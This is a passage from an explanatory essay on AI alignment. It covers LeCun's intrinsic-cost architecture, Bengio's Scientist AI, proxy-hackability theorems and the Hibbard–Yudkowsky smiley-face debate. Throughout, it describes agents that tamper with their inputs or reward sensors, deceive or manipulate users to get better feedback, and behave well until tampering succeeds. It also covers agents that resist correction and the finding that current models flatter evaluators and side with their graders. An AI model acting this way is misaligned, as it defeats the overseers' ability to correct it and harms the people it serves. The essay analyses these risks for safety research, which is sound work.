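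An agent wouldn't necessarily seek out this situation, just as most people who know that heroin feels good don't seek it out. But Byrnes thinks the agent's motivation could go wrong in two places. The frozen network has to rate scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to predict how well plans will score when they are unlike any the agent has tried. The agent's search makes errors in either more likely to matter, because it looks for whatever scores best. An agent that gives high scores to films of happy people might edit them until some odd visual texture scores even better. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from turning the film off.

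A commenter replied that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's internal variables as input, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce the first problem, but said it would make labelling harder. People would have to label variables that partly record how the agent is thinking about a scene, such as whether it is attending to a person's physical comfort or distress. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its variables can change while the intrinsic cost stays fixed. Everitt and colleagues had described the same danger for reward functions that take an agent's beliefs as input.

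Another commenter proposed training separate networks to translate the model's states into text that people can read. Designers could also update the upper levels of the world model very slowly, perhaps only between versions of the system, so that the cost function and the people checking it could keep up with the changes. Slow updates would make the mismatch easier to manage, but an agent that can't revise its most abstract ideas while it works would be worse at science, one of the main uses LeCun has in mind.

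LeCun's paper says that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, but also that another module, the configurator, may modulate it to produce different behaviour at different times. Designers would have to ensure that the configurator could never weaken a guardrail to make a task easier.

### The engineering reply

LeCun doesn't claim that he can write the right costs today. In remarks quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (2023), he compares worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI now to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920. Engineers made cars and aircraft safe by refining them over many years, and he expects AI to be made safe in the same way. He says mistakes along the way may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity.

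This reply is stronger for his architecture than for a language model, because the guardrails are in a known place where engineers can test them separately, and engineers can inspect the predicted result of a plan before the actor carries it out. *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a reader's notes on the paper, likewise argues that a separate cost module would make the system easier to interpret, though it also asks how anyone will specify the costs. The first products would control factories and robots, where designers need rules about pressure, speed and distance from people rather than a complete account of kindness. Designers would learn from each failure which rule to add, and they would have years of practice before anyone built a system as capable as a person.

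This is a good argument as long as failures are visible and people can still correct them. But testing could miss a fault like the care agent's. That agent treats patients faithfully until its chance of successful tampering passes 5/7, so tests of a less able version would reveal nothing to fix. Engineers could look for the fault by simulating better tampering, but they would have to think of it first. An agent that understands what a correction would do may also have a reason to prevent it, unlike a turbojet, which doesn't resist repair.

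Byrnes points out that nobody yet knows whether a suitable intrinsic cost is possible. He thinks that people sometimes being kind is a decent reason to expect one, but not a strong one, because human kindness might depend on growing up with a human body in a human community. He also objects to finishing every other part of the architecture first, because researchers could end up with a public recipe for capable, callous agents and none for kind ones. He would halt the rest of the programme until someone has solved the intrinsic cost problem.

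### Scientist AI, guaranteed-safe AI and the Era of Experience

Yoshua Bengio wants to get safety from a predictor that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. It could act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another system's action will cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, and a theory with a probability of 2 per cent says that a drug will certainly kill the patient. The estimated risk is then at least 2 per cent, so the Scientist AI blocks the drug, while Hibbard's agent would ignore that theory because it acts only on the most probable one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that this safety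 depends on honesty, which requires a different training objective. The writer Gwern had criticised the general idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that people will keep building agents because systems that choose their own actions will learn better and be worth more money than systems that only answer questions. Bengio partly concedes this in his plans, which, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, include using the system as a guardrail in the near term and as an agent in the longer term. The summary also says that Bengio's organisation, LawZero, has raised about $35 million of the billions that a full-scale model would need.

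The guaranteed-safe programme, set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), calls for a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. The AI system can be an opaque network, because the verifier checks its output or behaviour against the model and specification. For the care agent, the verifier might prove that no permitted dose stops the patient's heart, but the proof would not cover a drug interaction that the world model left out. Andrew Dickson raises this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that nobody will soon have models of the physical world precise enough for strong guarantees, so the proofs would at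 best cover rough approximations of it. The programme is more convincing for a power grid or software, which engineers can already model well, than for an agent that talks to people.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, propose rewards that users can adjust. They predict that agents will learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards grounded in measurements of the world. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. A network would choose and weigh these measurements, and the user's feedback would train that network. Silver and Sutton argue that this would let people correct a badly chosen reward before it did great damage. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025), Byrnes objects that a capable agent could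 get better feedback by deceiving or manipulating the user. In Armstrong's terms, the learning process is riggable, because the agent's actions can change which reward it ends up with. The agent might also tamper with a heart monitor, and the protection against that is supposed to be the user's judgement, which the agent could manipulate.

### Whether language models fit the frame

Today's most capable AI systems are language models, and nobody writes a utility function into them. Developers train a network to predict text and then adjust it with examples, human ratings and rewards, so the same network both predicts and chooses. In the discussion of his critique, Byrnes says this changes the safety problem. With an architecture like LeCun's, he can assume that one data structure holds the world model and another holds the values, even if each is a trillion numbers that nobody can interpret.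 A language model has no such labelled parts, so people have to infer a utility function from its behaviour.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Utility Engineering*. They presented models with pairs of outcomes described in a sentence or so and asked which they preferred. They asked each question several times and in both orders, because a model with no preference often just picks whichever option comes first. They then fitted a utility to each outcome $x$, with a mean $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that

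$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

This test can fail because the researchers chose the outcomes in advance, whereas any behaviour fits some utility function over histories. A model might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking could represent. Choosing at random between each pair would produce such cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires, and were more opposed to having their values changed in future.

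Some of the inferred values were ones no developer would have chosen. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the models did not consistently maximise their fitted utilities. When given open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time, whereas a true maximiser that understood the options would always choose it.

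Later work questions how stable such preferences are. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural values models express in surveys vary greatly with the format of the questions, and that a narrow choice of experiments can mislead. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the principles models state with their choices in specific situations, and found that a minor change to the prompt could often reverse a choice. Averaging over both orders of the options in a question removes the effect of order, but not the effects of other changes to the prompt.

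The striking exchange rates also depend on the researchers' assumption that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people, which can turn a slight preference into a large ratio. Suppose the utility of saving $N$ people is $0.1 \ln N$ plus a constant, and the constant is 0.23 higher for one country than for another. Saving one person from the first country is then worth as much as saving ten from the second, since $0.1 \ln 10$ is 0.23. But if the two variances sum to 1, a model asked to choose between equal numbers of people would favour the first country only 59 per cent of the time.

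## The objection that safety depends on the specification

Every design so far needs its designers to supply some account of what is valuable, whether as a reward, a description to match against a learned model, or a rule for interpreting what people do. Critics argue that mistakes in this account can undo the benefits of any architecture. Their argument has four premises:

1. A maximiser pursues whatever its utility function scores highly, whether or not its designers wanted it.
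2. A more capable maximiser can reach outcomes that its designers never imagined, and some of these score higher than anything they had in mind.
3. Any specification that people can give leaves out or misweighs something they value.
4. The agent may sacrifice what the specification leaves out, because doing so can raise the score.

A better architecture therefore does not by itself make an agent safe. An agent with a mistaken goal will pursue that goal more reliably if it has an accurate model, does not tamper with its inputs and does not change its goals.

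In Hibbard's equations, a maximiser follows its utility function by definition. Quantilizers follow theirs less closely, as do the language models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, which often did not choose the outcome with the highest fitted utility. The argument applies to real systems to the extent that they behave like maximisers.

Experiments give some support to the claim about capability. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which an agent's true performance rose with its score, then suddenly collapsed while the score kept rising. In one study, researchers deliberately gave agents flawed rewards in nine settings, and the agents exploited the flaws in five. A flaw doesn't always cause harm, but good behaviour from a weak agent is poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well.

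The claim that every specification is incomplete is false for chess, because the rules define winning. It is much more plausible for a specification of everything people value, and Hibbard's own first proposal became a test of it.

### Smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Isaac Asimov's idea of governing robots by laws. He argued that laws are ambiguous and could imagine "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines whose basic emotion was love for all people. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. What those machines learned would become the fixed values of more intelligent machines, which would also learn to predict future happiness. Hibbard warned against reducing these values to a single number, such as average happiness, because a machine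 might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy this goal with a drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and that the design would appear to work until the AI was powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard (2003) quotes the exchange in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. In a draft book chapter three years later, Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

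In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this a contradiction, because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face, which even simple neural networks could learn to do.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered in *Two draft papers* that "The AI *is* the code," so there is no separate AI to review the code and reject it if it does the wrong thing. He compared the problem to a perhaps apocryphal story about an army network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The tanks had all been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Even a network the size of a galaxy could have learned the same thing from those photographs. Similarly, a young AI can't make molecular faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. By the time it can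 make them, it is too late to correct it.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were talking about different parts of the agent. Greater intelligence improves the world model, which can distinguish a plastic face from a happy patient. But the utility comes from the recogniser that engineers fixed in place earlier, and a better world model doesn't change that recogniser.

Even a recogniser that can tell happy people from tiny plastic faces may not be enough. Suppose it scores a happy person at 1 and a plastic face at 0.01, and the agent maximises the total. If one person needs as much material as a million plastic faces, that material scores 1 as a person and 10,000 as faces, so the agent makes the plastic faces. Hibbard's warning about single numbers applies here too, since a different way of combining the scores could remove the incentive.

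In 2004 Hibbard proposed that the recogniser should keep learning, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because an AI could also manufacture things that its recogniser would count as people agreeing. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* discusses this dispute with more sympathy for Hibbard's side, and objects to the "strange definition" of intelligence in such arguments. This objection has force only if intelligence includes judging whether one's goals make sense, whereas in the utility-maximising framework the agent uses its intelligence only to predict and plan.

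Hibbard eventually admitted a different mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). He wrote that his design would lead an AI to modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily. He said his two-stage agent superseded the old idea and made the smiley-face argument "moot".

This admission supports the claim about incomplete specifications better than the smiley-face example does. As with the persuaded patient, even a perfect recogniser would not prevent the problem, because the specification left out people's interest in not being changed. Hibbard published versions of the idea in 2001, 2004 and 2008, which suggests that a careful author can overlook an omission for years even if it seems obvious afterwards.

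### The Golem Genie and human extinction

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue that human values are too complex for any moral theory yet written to serve as an AI's goal. They imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce one set of moral principles throughout the universe forever. The genie does exactly as told, like a golem in Jewish folklore, and is powerful enough to carry out the instruction in ways nobody expected.

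| Principle | What the genie might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with tiny minds that endlessly repeat one pleasant experience |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy as many human desires as possible | Rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground |

A more detailed specification doesn't necessarily help. Neuroscientists describe pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. If designers used that definition, an AI could apply the maximum gloss to one experience that is easy to provide. Muehlhauser and Helm favour basing an AI's goals on what people would want under ideal conditions, such as having better information.

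The genie example is good evidence against short written rules but weaker evidence against a utility function learned from people, since learning can capture details that no philosopher has put into words. Hibbard made this reply in a written debate from April to July 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that became MIRI. He agreed that any summary of values a person could write down would be inaccurate, but he thought that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to learn human values.

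Muehlhauser answered that capability does not imply motivation. A machine might learn what people value and use that knowledge to manipulate them. He compared making the first superintelligence learn and maximise human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

Hibbard then argued that every reasonable person gives extinction the lowest possible value. People's values may be inconsistent, and there may be no perfect way to combine them, but he argued that any adequate combination would also rank extinction lowest. His 2012 paper on the two-stage agent goes further and concludes that no unintended instrumental action by that agent will cause extinction, because "every sane human" rates it near the minimum.

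Muehlhauser had several objections:

- Most people think that some fates are worse than death, he said, and many think extinction would be better than the present world if it came without much suffering. The philosopher David Benatar has argued that it is better never to have been born.
- Designers would still have to define "human" and "extinction" for a machine that applies definitions literally.
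- Many terrible futures contain living people. An AI might lobotomise everyone or keep them in zoos. It might give people everything they want except novelty, and repeat a single wonderful experience until the Sun dies.

The disagreement about Benatar matters little for Hibbard's agent, which averages everyone's ratings. Even if one person in ten rated extinction at 1 and everyone else rated it at 0, the average would be only 0.1. Defining extinction is a more serious problem. Suppose an AI replaced everyone with computer simulations that it described as survivors. The modelled people of today would have to judge whether anyone had survived, and their answers might depend on how the AI presented the scene.

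Hibbard's conclusion also fails for a simpler reason. An agent that maximises expected utility can risk the worst outcome for a good enough chance of a better one. Suppose people rate ordinary life at 0.5, a much improved world at 0.9 and extinction at 0. A plan with a 70 per cent chance of the improved world and a 30 per cent chance of extinction has an expected rating of 0.63, so the agent prefers it to ordinary life. A concave function of the kind Hibbard's design requires does not always prevent this. With $f(x) = (3x - x^2)/2$, for example, the plan scores about 0.66 and ordinary life 0.625. The agent would refuse the gamble if people rated ordinary life at 0.99. People can therefore agree that extinction is the worst outcome and still space their other ratings in a way that leads the agent to risk it.

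Muehlhauser's examples of terrible futures with living people also show that agreement about the worst outcomes is little evidence of agreement about the best ones, which a maximiser pursues. Hibbard replied that people value liberty, so an accurate utility function would also penalise forced lobotomies. He thought the open question was how accurate the function had to be. His argument makes extinction less likely to be the agent's aim, but it does not show that a roughly accurate function would be safe.

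Hibbard called the use of AI in military and economic competition the greater danger. An AI might accurately learn the values of its wealthy and powerful owners and dominate everyone else on their behalf. Better specification would not solve this political problem, because the AI would already be doing what its owners wanted. Muehlhauser shared the concern, but was just as worried about well-meaning builders who ignore unintended consequences.

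### What happens to omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when leaving something out of a utility function must cause harm. In the paper's model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The agent's utility function, called the proxy, covers only $J < L$ of them. A resource constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, and each attribute $s_i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. Raising any attribute uses resources.

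If the agent settles on a state $s^*$ that maximises the proxy, then for every omitted attribute $k$,

$$s^*_k = b_k$$

The agent drives every attribute omitted from its utility function to the minimum. If a state left an omitted attribute above its minimum, the agent could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that counts, so the state could not be the best one.

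Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The first two are easier to measure, so the designers leave diversity and well-being out of the utility function they specify. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

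| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy maximised | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises from 16 to 20 at first, then falls below 16 while the proxy keeps rising. Designers who watched only the early results would not have seen a problem.

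A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the states that reach that level within the resource limit form a closed and bounded set, even ignoring the attributes' minimum values. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must either exceed the resource limit or make the outcome bad. Diminishing returns from each attribute help to satisfy this condition. When it holds, maximising the proxy pushes true utility down to any chosen level if the minimum for some omitted attribute is low enough.

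Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the minimum may not be low. In his example, people value the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, but the proxy counts only $x$. Neither can go below 0, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The agent ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at 0. If the world started at (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if it started at (2, 2), true utility rises from 4. Maximising a bad proxy can therefore leave people better off than they were, though not as well off as they could have been.

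The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, including Hibbard's, which runs from 0 to 1. No loss can be infinite on such a scale. But Neth shows the same kind of failure occurs with bounded utility, so designers can't avoid it by setting a lower limit.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

A proxy is safe to improve if a higher proxy score never means a worse true result. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy "hackable" if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

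$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the total reward a policy can expect. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Although this proxy omits the kitchen, it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another with a higher true value.

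Small changes in what people want can remove this protection. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives them equal value is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Letting the robot choose at random also removes the protection. Suppose each room is truly worth 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. A policy that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, scores 0.6 on both measures. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen has a true value of 1.5 but scores 0.5 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks the better policy lower.

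Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. Considering only policies that score close to the best under the proxy doesn't avoid this result. With a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the finite-set theorem by adding the condition that how often the policies visit each state and take each action there must vary in more than one direction. It also proves a similar impossibility result for errors in world models, with no matching guarantee for finite sets. A model-based agent can therefore have this problem in both its utility function and its predictions.

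The theorem gives reason to doubt that a narrow task is automatically safe to specify. A reward for running a factory is a poor proxy for everything else people value, so some policy that runs the factory better will be worse overall. But the definition of hackability is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only flaw is that it fails to reward some excellent policy the agent would never find, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Their results are also limited to finite environments and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

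In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how closely an agent's values must match people's to rule out disaster. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning one of them at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. An agent could agree with people about the first three settings but value the crash at 1. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so an agent could match people on more than 99.9999 per cent of them and still prefer the crash to everything else.

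For worlds with a finite number of states, they prove that a single error can be enough for disaster if people consider no state perfect. If people consider some states perfect, the agent must be wrong about all of those as well as the worst one. For worlds that vary continuously, a disastrous utility function always exists, however strict the test, because it can match people's values almost everywhere and spike narrowly at the worst state.

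Including every attribute doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent can still weigh them wrongly. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data about each, but may still serve as many meals as possible with no satisfaction. The possible harm depends on which combinations of attributes the world allows. A state in which no attribute can be raised without lowering another might be excellent or terrible by people's standards, and some set of weights makes each such state the agent's top choice.

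*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small error in weighting has a large effect. The proxy gives a reward of $M$ for reaching the real goal and a little for reaching a useful intermediate state. An agent can earn an average of $M/20$ per time step by staying in that intermediate state. If it reaches the real goal, it must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything more. If $M$ is 100 and that period lasts 1,000 time steps, pursuing the goal earns roughly 0.1 per time step, while staying put earns 5. Similarly, a hospital AI given a small reward for stocking medicine might keep stocking it and treat nobody.

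### Whether approximate values are enough

These theorems prove that bad proxies exist, but not that designers are likely to choose one. Cross and colleagues say that the spike in their proof is unnatural and that, under a strict test, they expect the most natural proxies to match people's values well. Trained networks tend to learn simple functions, and a function with a spike at the wrong place is rarely simple. But nobody can yet turn this into a probability, because a measure of simplicity depends on the choice of universal computer, as in AIXI.

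The distribution of errors matters more than their average size. Suppose the agent's score for each option is its true value plus an error, and the agent picks from the highest-scoring options. If true values sometimes reach extremes and errors rarely do, those options are likely to be good. If errors reach extremes more often than true values do, those options are mostly the ones with the largest errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results showing that harder optimisation remains useful when true values have the heavier tail, meaning that extremes are more common. As the tail of the error grows heavier, further optimisation becomes useless and can then become harmful.

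Approximate values may therefore be enough for an agent that chooses among familiar options, where designers can check the errors in those values. Designers can be less confident about an agent that invents new options, because they have no sample of the errors there. This is the strongest argument for limiting optimisation, for example with a quantilizer, and Cross and colleagues recommend such limits.

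Another reply is that current models already understand human concepts well. A language model can explain why a plastic smile isn't happiness, so it lacks much of the literalness that makes the Golem Genie dangerous. If designers could make a model's own concept of well-being its goal, they would not have to write down everything people value.

Training would still have to turn that concept into the model's goal. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't control which goals those systems acquire. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar that they now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. Critics, including the philosopher William MacAskill, reply that developers can shape and test a model in ways that evolution could not, and that an AI with imperfect values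 would not necessarily seize power.

The evidence from present systems doesn't settle this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that large models learn to look good when someone evaluates them, for instance by flattering users or writing at unnecessary length, and that their failures rarely look like a total collapse. These failures are mild, but they occur in models that can easily explain what is wrong with flattery. Højmark and colleagues likewise found that the o3 checkpoints they tested sided with their grader more often as training went on, and a better grasp of human concepts did not prevent this.

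The concept that an AI learns also leaves some questions unanswered. Yudkowsky pointed out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody was on life support then. People settled their views on such cases by arguing about them. An AI that creates new kinds of minds, or new ways to change old ones, will raise more of these questions, and today's human judgements can't answer them all.

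Designers might not need a complete specification if they can keep revising it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision can work under certain conditions. People give the agent a proxy for the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and replace it as circumstances change. In the recommendation example, people would start with a proxy for revenue and engagement, which each stood at 1, and stop or change the proxy once all four attributes reached 5. If the agent also keeps constant the attributes that each proxy leaves out, a suitable series of proxies leads to the best possible state.

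The proof assumes that people know which attributes matter most at each point, and that the agent won't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with the next revision. An agent that protects its present utility function would break the last assumption, so an incomplete specification is much more dangerous without a working solution to the shutdown problem.
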